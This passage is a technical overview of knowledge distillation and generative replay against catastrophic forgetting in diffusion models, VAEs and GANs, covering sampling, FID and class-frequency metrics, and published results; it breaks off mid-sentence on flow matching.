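# Knowledge distillation against catastrophic forgetting in continual learning of generative models

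## Diffusion models, forgetting and distillation in brief

A generative model is a neural network that produces new examples resembling its training data, such as pictures or text. This data often arrives in portions. If the network trains only on the newest portion, it soon loses the ability to generate what it learned from earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network, can counter this. The teacher in this case is a frozen copy of the model, saved before the new data arrived.

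Researchhave tried using distillation to reduce forgetting in several kinds of generative model: generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn by competing with a second network that tries to tell their images from real ones; variational autoencoders, which learn to compress images and restore them; diffusion models; and language models. At each step of generating an image, a diffusion model's network estimates the noise in it, and a student network can copy both these estimates and the finished image.

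### How a diffusion model makes an image

The recipe that most papers follow is the one that Ho, Jain and Abbeel set out in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), usually shortened to DDPM. Training starts by ruining images. It takes a clean image $x_0$, draws Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ with as many values as the image has, and mixes the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

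Here $t$ is the noise level, from 1 to $T$, and $a_t$ is the share of signal left at that level, which falls from almost 1 to almost 0. With the 1,000 levels and the schedule that Ho and colleagues chose, $a_{1000}$ is about 0.00004, so the last level is effectively pure noise. This gradual addition of noise is called the forward process. It has no learned parameters, and because the formula gives the noisy sample at any level in one step, training can pick levels at random.

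The network, $\varepsilon_\theta$, receives the noisy image and the level and has to estimate the noise. Its loss is the squared error:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\varepsilon}\,\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2$$

The correct answer is known, since the training program drew the noise itself. But $x_t$ alone does not determine it. Many clean images, each with its own noise, could have produced the same noisy one. Write $m$ for the average noise given $x_t$. For any prediction $c$,

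$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\varepsilon-c\rVert^2 \,\big|\, x_t\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\varepsilon-m\rVert^2 \,\big|\, x_t\big] + \lVert m-c\rVert^2$$

No prediction can reduce the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when $c = m$. So the network that minimises the loss predicts the average noise, $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon \mid x_t]$.

A dataset of one-pixel images makes the consequence plain. Suppose half the images have the value +1 and half −1, and take the level where $a_t$ is one half. If the noisy pixel is 0, the noise was either −1 (on top of a +1 image) or +1 (on top of a −1 image), with equal probability. The best prediction is therefore 0. Rearranging the mixing formula turns any noise prediction into an estimate of the clean image,

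$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{a_t}}$$

and here that estimate is also 0, a grey that occurs nowhere in the data. *Posterior Matching Distillation* (2026) states the general point: even an ideal denoiser returns one mean, which does not describe the range of clean images that could lie behind the same noisy input.

To get a real image out of such averages, the model works backwards from pure noise in steps. This is the reverse process. One step from level $t$ down to a lower level $s$ is

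$$x_s = \sqrt{a_s}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-a_s-\sigma^2}\;\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + \sigma z$$

where $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ sets how much of it to add. The step estimates the clean image, then puts back about as much noise as belongs at level $s$. DDPM goes down one level at a time, with $\sigma^2 = \frac{1-a_s}{1-a_t}\left(1-\frac{a_t}{a_s}\right)$.

DDPM needs many small steps because it draws each step from a single bell curve, or Gaussian. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the true distribution of cleaner images, given a noisy one, is close to Gaussian when the change in noise is small but can have several peaks when the change is large. In the one-pixel example, a long jump back from 0 should land near +1 or near −1, which requires two peaks, and a bell curve has only one. Taking many steps makes sampling slow. On a single graphics card, Song,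 Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, needed about 20 hours to draw 50,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels from a DDPM, compared with less than a minute from a GAN. This is too slow for a teacher that has to supply images throughout a student's training.

Song and colleagues' alternative, DDIM, uses the same trained network. The training loss depends only on how $x_t$ relates to $x_0$, not on how one noise level leads to the next, so the sampler can skip levels and set $\sigma$ to zero. With $\sigma$ at zero, sampling is deterministic, and the starting noise determines the image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they measured FID, a distance from real images for which lower is better. DDIM scored 13.36 with ten steps, 6.84 with twenty, 4.16 with a hundred and 4.04 with a thousand. The same network scored 41.07 with ten steps when the sampler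 added fresh noise at each step, as DDPM does.

Sampling in few steps still loses detail, because each estimate $\hat{x}_0$ is an average over the images that $x_t$ could have come from. At the start, $x_t$ carries almost no information about any image, so the estimate is close to the mean of the whole training set. Each step rules out some candidates, and the next estimate averages over fewer of them. A sampler with a thousand steps narrows the candidates gradually, but one with two steps jumps from heavy noise almost straight to a finished picture, which keeps the blur of an average over many candidates. Masip, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning of Diffusion Models with Generative Distillation*, looked at this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes. Two DDIM steps gave recognisable but smooth garments, and ten gave decent ones. On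 CIFAR-10, two steps gave nothing recognisable, ten gave slightly smooth objects, and a hundred gave sharper ones. The number of steps the teacher uses to make an image (the teacher steps) therefore determines both how much computation its help takes and how good its examples are.

### Catastrophic forgetting and the remedies

Continual learning means updating a model as data arrives, without retraining it from scratch each time. Each portion of data is called a task. The usual image experiments split ten classes into five tasks of two, so a model might learn shirts and boots first, then coats and bags. Fine-tuning on only the new task normally gives the lower baseline for performance, and joint training on the data from all tasks so far gives the upper one. But joint training takes more compute with every task, and the old data may no longer be available because of privacy rules or storage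 limits.

Fine-tuning causes forgetting because the same weights serve every task, but the loss covers only the new data. When a model trained on shirts is fine-tuned on coats and bags, gradient descent can change any weight that the shirts depended on, since the loss does not penalize worse shirts. Freezing all the weights would prevent forgetting but also stop the model from learning new tasks. This trade-off is known as the stability-plasticity dilemma.

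Remedies for catastrophic forgetting fall into three families. Rehearsal mixes examples of earlier tasks into the new data, either stored real examples (experience replay) or images that the teacher generates (generative replay). Regularisation adds a loss term that penalises changes to the network's outputs or to the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Architectural methods give tasks separate parameters, so that training on a new task cannot overwrite the parameters of earlier ones.

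Forgetting may explain only part of the gap between any of these and joint training. In *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-Observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) split image datasets into random portions, trained a network on each in turn, kept a copy after each one and pooled the features of all the copies so that nothing could be lost. A simple classifier still performed worse on the pooled features than on those of a network trained on all the data so far. Training on examples together evidently teaches a network something that training on them in turn does not. In their experiments, distillation preserved old knowledge without restoring this benefit, while replay of stored examples restored some of it. They studied networks that extract features from images, and whether generators behave the same way is an open question, but it would be unwise to expect distillation to close the gap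 entirely.

### Distillation, from classifiers to a model's own past

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave distillation its name in 2015. Their original purpose was compression, which meant training a small classifier, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. An ordinary training label gives only the correct class, such as shirt. A trained classifier might assign 70% to shirt, 25% to coat and 5% to dress, and those proportions indicate which classes resemble each other. The student trains on these soft labels, usually at a raised temperature, which means dividing the network's raw scores by a constant greater than 1 before turning them into probabilities. This flattens the distribution and gives the small probabilities more weight in the loss.

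In *Learning without Forgetting*, Zhizhong Li and Derek Hoiem used distillation to reduce forgetting. Before a new task begins, the trainer freezes a copy of the network to serve as the teacher. Both networks then process the new task's images, so the procedure needs no old data. The student learns to fit the new labels while reproducing the teacher's outputs for the old classes.

Distilling only on inputs from the new task does not guarantee that the student agrees with the teacher on earlier ones. A student that matches the teacher on coats and bags may still differ from it on shirts. This is less of a problem for classifiers, because a photograph of a coat still produces informative scores for the older classes. To generate a shirt, however, a diffusion model has to process noisy shirts, which noisy coats resemble only when the noise is heavy. Generative distillation, proposed by Masip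 and colleagues, uses the teacher to generate inputs from earlier tasks and trains the student to match the teacher's noise predictions on them.

In the diffusion literature, "distillation" also commonly refers to training a student for other purposes, often faster sampling. The student then learns to generate images in a few steps that are as good as those the teacher generates in many. Both models cover the same data, but the student is meant to learn a different, shorter reverse process. Distillation against forgetting instead aims to preserve the teacher's reverse process for old data, whatever the number of steps, while the student also learns new data. A student distilled for speed can still forget as much as any other network when it is trained on the next task.

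### Measuring what a generator has kept

The standard measure of a generator is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). Real and generated images both go through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, which turns each image into 2,048 numbers. The evaluator fits a Gaussian to each cloud of points, with means $\mu_r, \mu_g$ and covariances $\Sigma_r, \Sigma_g$, and computes

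$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2\big(\Sigma_r^{1/2}\Sigma_g\Sigma_r^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term grows when the generated images differ on average from the real ones, and the second when their variety differs. Heusel and colleagues tested the measure by corrupting a set of real images. It rose steadily as they increased the noise, the blur, or the share of images from outside the set.

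FID compares two sets of images, so it does not always track the quality of individual images. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, raised the number of denoising steps in the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 15 to 50. The images scored better on ImageReward, which rates each image individually, but their FID against a set of everyday photographs got worse. Two thirds of the increase in FID came from a shift towards simpler compositions with a single subject.

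A more serious limitation for continual learning is that a single number cannot show which classes have gone missing. Class-frequency divergence addresses this by using a separate classifier to label the generated images, then computing the KL divergence $\sum_c p_c \ln(p_c/q_c)$ between the true class shares $p_c$ and the generated shares $q_c$. The divergence is zero when the shares agree and grows without limit as any class's generated share approaches zero. For example, if ten classes should be equally common but the two newest together make up 90% of the output and the other eight split the rest equally, the divergence is about 1.36.

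The results of Masip and colleagues show that FID alone can be badly misleading. On Fashion-MNIST, fine-tuning ended at an FID of 68.8, and distillation on the new task's images, in the manner of *Learning without Forgetting*, ended at 65.0. Their divergences were much further apart, at 4.82 and 0.37, because the fine-tuned model had almost stopped producing some classes, while the distilled model still produced most of them, though in poor quality. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning had the better FID, 55.8 against 62.1, but more than twice the divergence. Divergence alone can miss poor image quality, because it counts a smeared shirt as a shirt as long as the classifier does. On Fashion-MNIST, experience replay with 100 stored images reached a divergence of 0.33, close to distillation's 0.37, but had a much better FID of 33.3.

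Other papers score each task separately. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, write $\mathrm{FID}_i(m_k)$ for the FID on task $i$ of the model as it stands after task $k$. After all $T$ tasks they report the average FID and the forgetting:

$$A = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\mathrm{FID}_i(m_T), \qquad F = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\big(\mathrm{FID}_k(m_T)-\mathrm{FID}_k(m_k)\big)$$

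Forgetting is thus the average rise in a task's FID since the model learned it. The last task always contributes zero, which lowers the average slightly when there are few tasks. A low value can also mean that the model had learned little. Wang and colleagues tested two penalties on weight changes, without distillation, over 20 tasks from the photograph collection ImageNet. With the first penalty, the model ended with an average FID of 74.3 and forgetting of 41.3. With the second, forgetting was lower, at 34.2, but the average FID was worse, at 86.1. Subtracting forgetting from the average FID gives the mean FID when each task was learned, which was 33.0 with the first penalty and 51.9 with the second. The model with less forgetting had therefore learned the tasks much less well on average.

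Such figures can be compared within a paper but almost never between papers. One reason is that FID computed from a finite sample is too high, by an amount that depends on the number of images. For good generators and large samples, the error is small and consistent: *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports values 0.66 higher on average with 25,000 images than with 50,000. With small samples, the error can dominate the score. In a test on radiology images, *M3-Score* (2026) found that the mean FID of one unchanged generator fell from 169.5 to 67.3 as the sample size increased twentyfold. The error also depends on the generator, and *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) shows the ranking of two GANs of identical design reversing as the sample grows. Scoring each task separately makes these problems worse because fewer images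 are available per task. A two-class task in CIFAR-10 has only 2,000 test images, fewer than the 2,048 features whose covariance the formula needs.

Image resolution affects FID because Inception accepts only one input size. Images of 32 × 32 pixels must first be enlarged, and the resizing method alone can change FID by as much as the improvements that papers claim, according to work reviewed in *The FID Lottery* (2026). FID also depends on whether the network is given class labels. Wang and colleagues' network is, so an evaluator can generate equal numbers of images from every class, whereas Masip and colleagues' network is not, so its FID worsens if it generates too few images of some class. The choice of real images affects the score as well. The CIFAR-10 model of Ho and colleagues scores 3.17 against the training images and 5.24 against the test images.

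Published FIDs for a diffusion model trained on all of CIFAR-10, without continual learning, include 3.17 from Ho and colleagues, 23.3 from Wang and colleagues, who average over tasks and sample in 50 steps, and 31.9 from Masip and colleagues, who sample in 20. Some of that spread reflects real differences in model quality, since Masip and colleagues trained their continual models for about a fifth as many updates as the original DDPM. An FID of 42 after five tasks might therefore be very poor in one paper and good in another, and readers can judge it by comparing it with the same paper's results for joint training and fine-tuning.

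## Copying finished outputs in earlier generators

Before diffusion models became the usual way to generate images, researchers tried using distillation to prevent forgetting in variational autoencoders and GANs. Both generate an image in one pass, turning a latent code (a short list of random numbers) directly into a picture. A student can therefore copy only the teacher's finished pictures and, in models that also have an encoder to turn pictures back into codes, its latent codes.

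Most of this work dates from 2017 to 2021. The survey *Continual Learning for Generative AI* (2025) has chapters on language, multimodal, robot-action and diffusion models, but none on GANs or autoencoders. Some work on autoencoders continued, though. *Forget Less by Learning Together through Concept Consolidation* (2026) cites later distillation methods by Ye and Bors alongside the generative distillation of Masip and colleagues. The early experiments still matter because they exposed problems that do not depend on the type of generator.

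### A teacher and student pair of autoencoders

In a variational autoencoder, the encoder turns an image $x$ into a probability distribution over latent codes, $q(z \mid x)$, called the posterior. The decoder turns a code back into an image. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and pulls the posteriors towards a fixed distribution, the prior, so that codes drawn from the prior decode into plausible images.

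Ramapuram, Gregorova and Kalousis (2017), in *Lifelong Generative Modeling*, trained these models in pairs. When a new task begins, the frozen teacher decodes random codes into images of earlier tasks, and these join the new task's real images in the student's training data. After $k$ earlier tasks, real images make up $1/(k+1)$ of the mixture, which gives every task an equal share. This much is generative replay. The distillation lies in an extra loss term for each teacher image $\hat{x}$:

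$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q_{\text{student}}(z \mid \hat{x})\,\big\Vert\, q_{\text{teacher}}(z \mid \hat{x})\big)$$

This KL divergence between the two encoders' posteriors keeps the student close to the teacher's arrangement of old images in latent space. When the task ends, the student is frozen and replaces the old teacher, and a new student starts from its weights. The method therefore stores two networks regardless of the number of tasks.

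A standard Gaussian prior would be a poor source of replay. Random codes rarely land far from its centre, so the teacher would seldom generate images from a task whose codes lie that far out, and a code that falls between two tasks decodes into a mixture of both. Ramapuram and colleagues therefore split the code into a continuous part and a discrete part intended to identify the task. The teacher can then generate equal numbers of images from each earlier task by fixing the discrete part and varying the continuous part. In the final version of the loss, the consistency term applies only to the discrete part.

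They also tried making the student's decoder match the teacher's, but this hurt both the quality of generated images and the fit to test data. They attribute this to the extra term conflicting with the decoder's existing target, the teacher's image. The finding may be specific to training without labels, since they note that VASE, a later model that used class labels, did benefit from matching decoders.

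Ramapuram and colleagues compared their teacher and student pair mainly with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a regularisation method that penalises changes to important weights. On the ten handwritten digits of MNIST, learned one at a time, EWC did better on the usual autoencoder loss (149 against 165, lower is better). But the teacher and student pair generated much better images, which matters more for a generator, with a Fréchet distance of 128 against 193 (lower is also better). The teacher slowed training modestly. On one task of 44,218 portraits, a pass through the data took 57 seconds, compared with 43 for an ordinary autoencoder. Quality still declined slowly from task to task. Ramapuram and colleagues attribute this mainly to the blurry images that autoencoders generate, whose flaws compound when each student learns from the previous one's output.

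### Matching images made from the same code

GANs generate sharper images, but most have no encoder, which leaves only the picture to match. Wu, Herranz and colleagues (2018), in *Memory Replay GANs*, worked with generators that take a latent code $z$ and a class label $c$, and compared two uses of the frozen teacher. The first, joint retraining, is generative replay. The second, replay alignment, gives both generators the same code and the same old label and penalises the difference between their pictures, pixel by pixel:

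$$L_{\mathrm{RA}} = \mathbb{E}_{z,\,c}\,\lVert G_{\text{student}}(z,c) - G_{\text{teacher}}(z,c)\rVert^2$$

The student's images can be compared with the teacher's pixel by pixel because the student starts from the teacher's weights. At first, the same code gives exactly the same bedroom in both networks, and the loss keeps it that way. The comparison would make no sense for two arbitrary pictures of bedrooms. The method also needs no old data, since it can draw random codes and old labels without limit.

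The two uses of the teacher often scored about the same when the generated images were tested with a classifier trained on real ones. After ten tasks on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the classifier recognised 66.5% of the digits from joint retraining and 66.8% of those from replay alignment, compared with 10.1% for fine-tuning and 84.8% for joint training. Wu and colleagues also ran the reverse test, training a classifier on generated digits and testing it on real ones, which requires the generated digits to be varied as well as recognisable. Joint retraining fell to 20.1% and alignment to 49.4%. A stronger network raised these scores to 51.0% and 71.0%, but alignment still scored higher. On the simpler MNIST digits, however, joint retraining scored slightly higher, at 96.8% against 93.9%.

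On four kinds of scene (bedrooms, kitchens, churches and towers), alignment reached an FID of 37.7, joint retraining 49.7 and fine-tuning 110.1. With alignment, a given code kept producing the same bedroom, with the same furniture and viewpoint, whereas joint retraining preserved only the ability to generate bedrooms. These results favour copying the teacher's outputs over just training on them, at least for harder images. They do not completely isolate the effect of copying, because joint retraining, unlike alignment, also trains the discriminator and a classifier on the teacher's images.

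### Lifelong GAN

Replay and alignment both rely on making up inputs for old tasks, which isn't possible in image-to-image translation. A model that turns line drawings of shoes into photographs needs a drawing as input, but it can only generate photographs. Once the old drawings are gone, replay can't recreate the old training pairs. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2019) therefore used distillation in *Lifelong GAN*. They call this the first use of distillation in continual learning of generators, although Wu and colleagues had described replay alignment as "aligned distillation" a year earlier.

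Lifelong GAN builds on BicycleGAN, an image-to-image model that learns from pairs: an input image $A$, such as the drawing, and a target $B$, such as the photograph. A drawing does not determine a shoe's colour or material, so a latent code carries that information. BicycleGAN trains an encoder $E$ and a generator $G$ in two loops:

- From picture to code and back: $E$ encodes the real photograph $B$, and $G$ has to reconstruct $B$ from that code and the drawing $A$.
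- From code to picture and back: $G$ makes a photograph from $A$ and a random code $z$, and $E$ has to recover $z$ from the result.

In both loops a discriminator also judges whether the generated photographs look real. Lifelong GAN adds two distillation terms to each loop, comparing the student ($E_t$, $G_t$) with the teacher ($E_{t-1}$, $G_{t-1}$). For the first loop they are

$$\lVert E_t(B)-E_{t-1}(B)\rVert_1 + \lVert G_t(A,E_t(B))-G_{t-1}(A,E_{t-1}(B))\rVert_1$$

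and for the second

$$\lVert G_t(A,z)-G_{t-1}(A,z)\rVert_1 + \lVert E_t(G_t(A,z))-E_{t-1}(G_{t-1}(A,z))\rVert_1$$

The subscript 1 marks the L1 distance, the sum of absolute differences. Zhai and colleagues chose it over squared error (L2) to avoid blurry images. Suppose a pixel should be black in seven cases out of ten and white in three, and the student cannot tell the cases apart. As in noise prediction, squared error is lowest at the mean, which here is grey, while absolute error is lowest at the median, which is black. If the student can match the teacher exactly, both losses reach zero at the same point, so the choice matters only where the match is imperfect, as it normally is in a network whose weights have to serve several tasks.

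### One input, two targets

Zhai and colleagues found that when only new data is available, computing these distillation terms on the new task's images makes them conflict with the new task's loss. Suppose the first task was shoes and the second is to turn labelled diagrams of buildings into photographs of façades. Given a diagram, the student minimizes the new task's loss by producing the façade, but minimizes the distillation loss by producing whatever the shoe model would, so it can't do both. With two squared errors of equal weight, the best compromise is the average of the two pictures. With two absolute errors, the best output is the target with the larger weight, so the student either fails to learn façades or stops following the teacher. The same conflict arises in diffusion models when the student has to match the teacher on the new task's images.

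To fix this, they computed the distillation terms on different inputs, made from the current data in two ways. Montage cuts small random patches from the current input images and pastes them into a new one. Swap reverses each pair, so the generator receives the photograph and the encoder receives the diagram. Neither kind of input occurs in the new task, so the student can copy the teacher on them without contradicting the new targets. The inputs have to be new for every task, because the network could otherwise learn them during earlier tasks.

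Zhai and colleagues tested the method on four sequences. For each sequence, the table gives the accuracy of a classifier trained on real images and tested on generated ones, then the accuracy of a classifier trained on generated images and tested on real ones.

| Sequence | Fine-tuning | Generative replay | Lifelong GAN | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits to outlines, 3 tasks | 58.0 / 61.6 | impossible | 95.9 / 96.1 | 94.3 / 96.8 |
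| Shoes, then façades | 39.7 / 49.9 | impossible | 98.9 / 99.4 | 99.3 / 99.0 |
| Digits from labels, 4 tasks | 21.6 / 21.2 | 97.5 / 85.6 | 97.5 / 87.8 | 98.1 / 87.7 |
| Flowers from labels, 5 tasks | 20.0 / 19.6 | 87.6 / 60.4 | 98.4 / 85.6 | 96.4 / 83.6 |

On shoes and façades, removing both montage and swap cut the two accuracies to 66.8% and 59.8%. Restoring montage alone raised them to 97.6% and 86.8%, and adding swap recovered the rest. Most of the benefit of distillation therefore depended on avoiding the conflict.

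In the flower sequence, both replay and Lifelong GAN produced images with artefacts during the third task, irises. Replay reused these images as training data, so the artefacts grew stronger and spread to all the flowers. Lifelong GAN's later tasks were affected much less.

Lifelong GAN equals or beats joint training on these accuracies, but people preferred the images from joint training. Zhai and colleagues showed 20 participants pairs of images and asked which looked better. Participants chose Lifelong GAN's flowers over those from replay 91.4% of the time, but over those from joint training only 28.2% of the time. For shoes and façades, they chose Lifelong GAN's images over those from joint training 27.5% of the time. Like class-frequency divergence, the accuracies can miss poor image quality, so they overstate how much the model kept.

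*Piggyback GAN* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by members of the same group, measured the decline. After Lifelong GAN had been trained to make street photographs, training it on further tasks worsened its FID on the street photographs from 122.5 to 160.3 and then to 221.1. *Hyper-LifelongGAN* (Zhai, Chen and Mori, 2021) concluded that auxiliary inputs cannot fully remove conflicts caused by sharing the whole network between tasks. For example, if the first task turns photographs into Monets and the second turns photographs into Japanese prints, both tasks have the same inputs, so a single network cannot determine which style to produce, whichever images are used for distillation.

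Their new design kept distillation but gave each task its own small set of parameters, which also allowed a cleaner test of the distillation inputs. Over four tasks, the average FID (lower is better) was 119.0 when they distilled on the new task's ordinary inputs, 110.8 on random noise and 101.4 on swapped images. The ordinary inputs carried a conflicting target, while the swapped images were real images in an unfamiliar role.

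### Storing changes to a fixed network

Separate parameters can also replace distillation altogether. Cong, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *GAN Memory with No Forgetting*, started from a GAN trained on faces and froze all 52.2 million of its parameters. For each new task they learned only how to rescale and shift its filters, the small grids of weights that detect and draw patterns. If $W$ is one such grid, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the task uses

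$$\hat{W} = \gamma\,\frac{W-m}{s} + b$$

and learns the two numbers $\gamma$ and $b$. The pattern within the grid stays as it was, and only its strength and offset change. Surprisingly, this was enough to turn a generator of faces into one of flowers, cathedrals, cats, brain scans, chest X-rays or cartoon faces, and where Cong and colleagues compared it with fine-tuning every weight, it gave better FIDs.

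Forgetting is impossible in this design, because training on cats changes nothing that the flower generator uses. When replay alignment started from the same face model and learned the same six tasks in order, its images of the early tasks became blurrier with each new task. The design needs more storage, though, because each task adds 10.6 million parameters. After five tasks, the additions are larger than the original network. Compression helps when tasks are alike. For six kinds of butterfly, Cong and colleagues cut the added parameters from 63.6 million to 7.8 million while the average FID rose only from 31.9 to 32.1, though the FID for the last butterfly worsened from 40.0 to 49.3. The user must also specify which task's parameters to load, and the method needs a base model well trained on the same type of data.

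Zhai, Chen and Mori's test on the two painting styles puts figures on the trade between storage and quality:

| Method | Parameters added for the second style | Average FID |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 7.84 million | 103.0 |
| Piggyback GAN (frozen old filters, some new ones) | 4.38 million | 104.5 |
| Hyper-LifelongGAN (distillation, small per-task parts) | 0.19 million | 96.8 |
| Lifelong GAN, improved (distillation, almost all shared) | 0.01 million | 110.6 |

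The improved Lifelong GAN used separate normalisation settings for each style, which it needed to tell the styles apart. Hyper-LifelongGAN's lead over separate networks comes largely from its different architecture, since separate networks with that architecture scored 99.0. Distillation in an almost fully shared network gave an FID about 8 points worse than separate networks, but avoided nearly all of their extra storage. Giving each task 0.19 million parameters of its own removed that gap.

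## Why training on generated images degrades a diffusion model

Generative replay can leave a diffusion model worse off than no remedy at all, even though diffusion models usually make better images than autoencoders do. When Masip and colleagues tried it on Fashion-MNIST, the FID after five tasks was three times as high as after plain fine-tuning. Much of the degradation comes from small errors made by the sampler that turns the teacher's noise predictions into images. The student learns these errors as if they were data.

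### The algorithm and what it teaches

In Masip and colleagues' version of generative replay, each training step on task $i$ runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of real images from the new task, and generate equally many images with the teacher, using $N$ DDIM steps from random starting noise.
2. Pick a noise level for each image, draw fresh noise, and mix the two.
3. Let the student predict the noise in every noisy image, and compare each prediction with the noise actually drawn.
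4. Update the student's weights to reduce a weighted sum of the errors.

With $x_t$ for a noisy real image and $\tilde{x}_t$ for a noisy generated one, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{replay}} = \frac{1}{i}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2 + \Big(1-\frac{1}{i}\Big)\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(\tilde{x}_t,t)\rVert^2$$

The new task thus counts for half of the loss when it is the second and a fifth when it is the fifth. If the teacher generates images from its $i-1$ tasks equally often, every task gets the same share, $1/i$. Palma, Jones and colleagues (2026) show in *Trajectory Replay* that a constant weight instead makes a task's share shrink geometrically with its age. With a constant weight of one half, the first of five tasks would get a sixteenth of the loss.

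Both terms are squared errors against freshly drawn noise, so together they make up the ordinary diffusion loss on a mixture of real new images and generated old ones. The network that minimises it predicts the average noise under that mixture. Let $p_t(x)$ be the density of noisy new images at $x$ and $m(x,t)$ the average noise in them, and let $\tilde{p}_t$ and $\tilde{m}$ be the same quantities for the teacher's samples. The ideal student predicts

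$$\varepsilon^*(x,t)=\frac{\frac{1}{i}\,p_t(x)\,m(x,t)+\big(1-\frac{1}{i}\big)\,\tilde{p}_t(x)\,\tilde{m}(x,t)}{\frac{1}{i}\,p_t(x)+\big(1-\frac{1}{i}\big)\,\tilde{p}_t(x)}$$

For a noisy shirt image that is very unlikely to have come from the new task, $p_t(x)$ is close to zero and the prediction reduces to $\tilde{m}$, the average noise under the teacher's samples. The formula doesn't include real shirts, so if the teacher's sampler blurs shirts, the model is trained to produce blurred ones. As Palma and colleagues point out, longer training cannot recover the lost detail.

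### A one-pixel illustration

Denoising a Gaussian distribution is a good way to isolate this effect. *Diffusion models for Gaussian distributions* (2024) acknowledges that nobody needs a diffusion model to sample from a Gaussian, but theorists can work out every error exactly in that setting. The following example is a Gaussian illustration, not an experiment. Its images have one pixel, whose values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The example assumes that every network fits its training data perfectly, and it ignores the new task.

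It helps to write the noise level as an angle $\varphi$, with $\cos\varphi=\sqrt{a_t}$ and $\sin\varphi=\sqrt{1-a_t}$. Pure noise is then at 90 degrees and a clean image at 0. A two-step sampler with equal steps goes from 90 to 45 to 0 degrees. Suppose the teacher has learned data with standard deviation $s$:

- At 90 degrees the noisy pixel $x$ contains no information about the image, so the teacher estimates the clean pixel as 0 and the noise as $x$. The DDIM step to 45 degrees gives $x\sin 45^\circ = x/\sqrt{2}$.
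- At 45 degrees the best estimate of the clean pixel is $\sqrt{2}\,\frac{s^2}{1+s^2}$ times the noisy one. The next stop is the clean image, so the sampler returns this estimate.

Multiplying the two factors gives $\frac{s^2}{1+s^2}\,x$. The starting noise has standard deviation 1, so the teacher's samples have standard deviation $s^2/(1+s^2)$. For the first teacher, with $s=1$, that is 0.5. A student that fits these samples perfectly becomes the next teacher, and its samples have standard deviation 0.2. Two more rounds give 0.038 and 0.0015. In a sequence of five tasks, the first task is replayed four times, which removes almost all the variety from its samples.

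Smaller steps do less damage. For $s=1$, each step multiplies the pixel by the cosine of the angle it covers, so $N$ steps leave a standard deviation of $\cos(90^\circ/N)^N$. Repeating the calculation for later rounds gives:

| Teacher steps | Standard deviation after one round | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.0015 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The first teacher's noise predictions were exactly right at every noise level, so the loss came entirely from the sampler. A student trained to copy those predictions rather than the finished images would have avoided it. Generative distillation is based on this idea.

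The same shrinkage occurs with more pixels and other angles. *Geometry-Aware Discretization Error of Diffusion Models* (Hurault, Moreau and Peyré, 2026) derives the leading error for Gaussian data in any number of dimensions. With a perfect network, deterministic sampling reduces the variance in every direction. Adding fresh noise at each step can cancel this error, at least under one common noise schedule. But in the paper's experiments on real images, less added noise worked better when the sampler took few steps, as a teacher's sampler usually does.

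### Replay results on images

Masip and colleagues varied the number of teacher steps. The table gives FID and class-frequency divergence after the last of the five tasks.

| Method | Fashion-MNIST: FID | Divergence | CIFAR-10: FID | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, 2 teacher steps | 211.8 | 3.39 | 166.7 | 1.45 |
| Replay, 10 teacher steps | 121.4 | 0.98 | 96.4 | 0.74 |
| Replay, 100 teacher steps | 57.5 | 0.61 | 66.5 | 0.43 |
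| Fine-tuning | 68.8 | 4.82 | 55.8 | 1.14 |
| Joint training | 15.5 | 0.08 | 31.9 | 0.12 |

More teacher steps helped a great deal, as expected from the Gaussian example, but replay beat fine-tuning on FID only once, with 100 steps on Fashion-MNIST. This comparison slightly favors fine-tuning, because much of its FID score comes from sharp images of the newest classes. Replay with 10 or 100 steps had clearly better divergence than fine-tuning on both datasets.

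The example doesn't fully explain the remaining gap to joint training. With 100 sampling steps, a perfect network would keep about 95% of the standard deviation after four rounds, yet the measured FID on Fashion-MNIST was almost four times that of joint training. Real networks also fit their data imperfectly, and replay carries those errors into later rounds. Sampling with 100 steps is also slow. On CIFAR-10, replay with only ten sampling steps took 1.88 seconds per training step, compared with 0.38 for fine-tuning.

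Replay also performed badly in Palma and colleagues' more recent runs. With a diffusion model, its final FID was 184.9 on Fashion-MNIST and 84.3 on CIFAR-10, compared with 67.7 and 53.6 for fine-tuning. On 100 classes of ImageNet photographs, split into three tasks, replay and fine-tuning scored about the same (106.3 and 105.8).

They also tested replay with flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the network predicts the direction from noise to image. The results were better but mixed:

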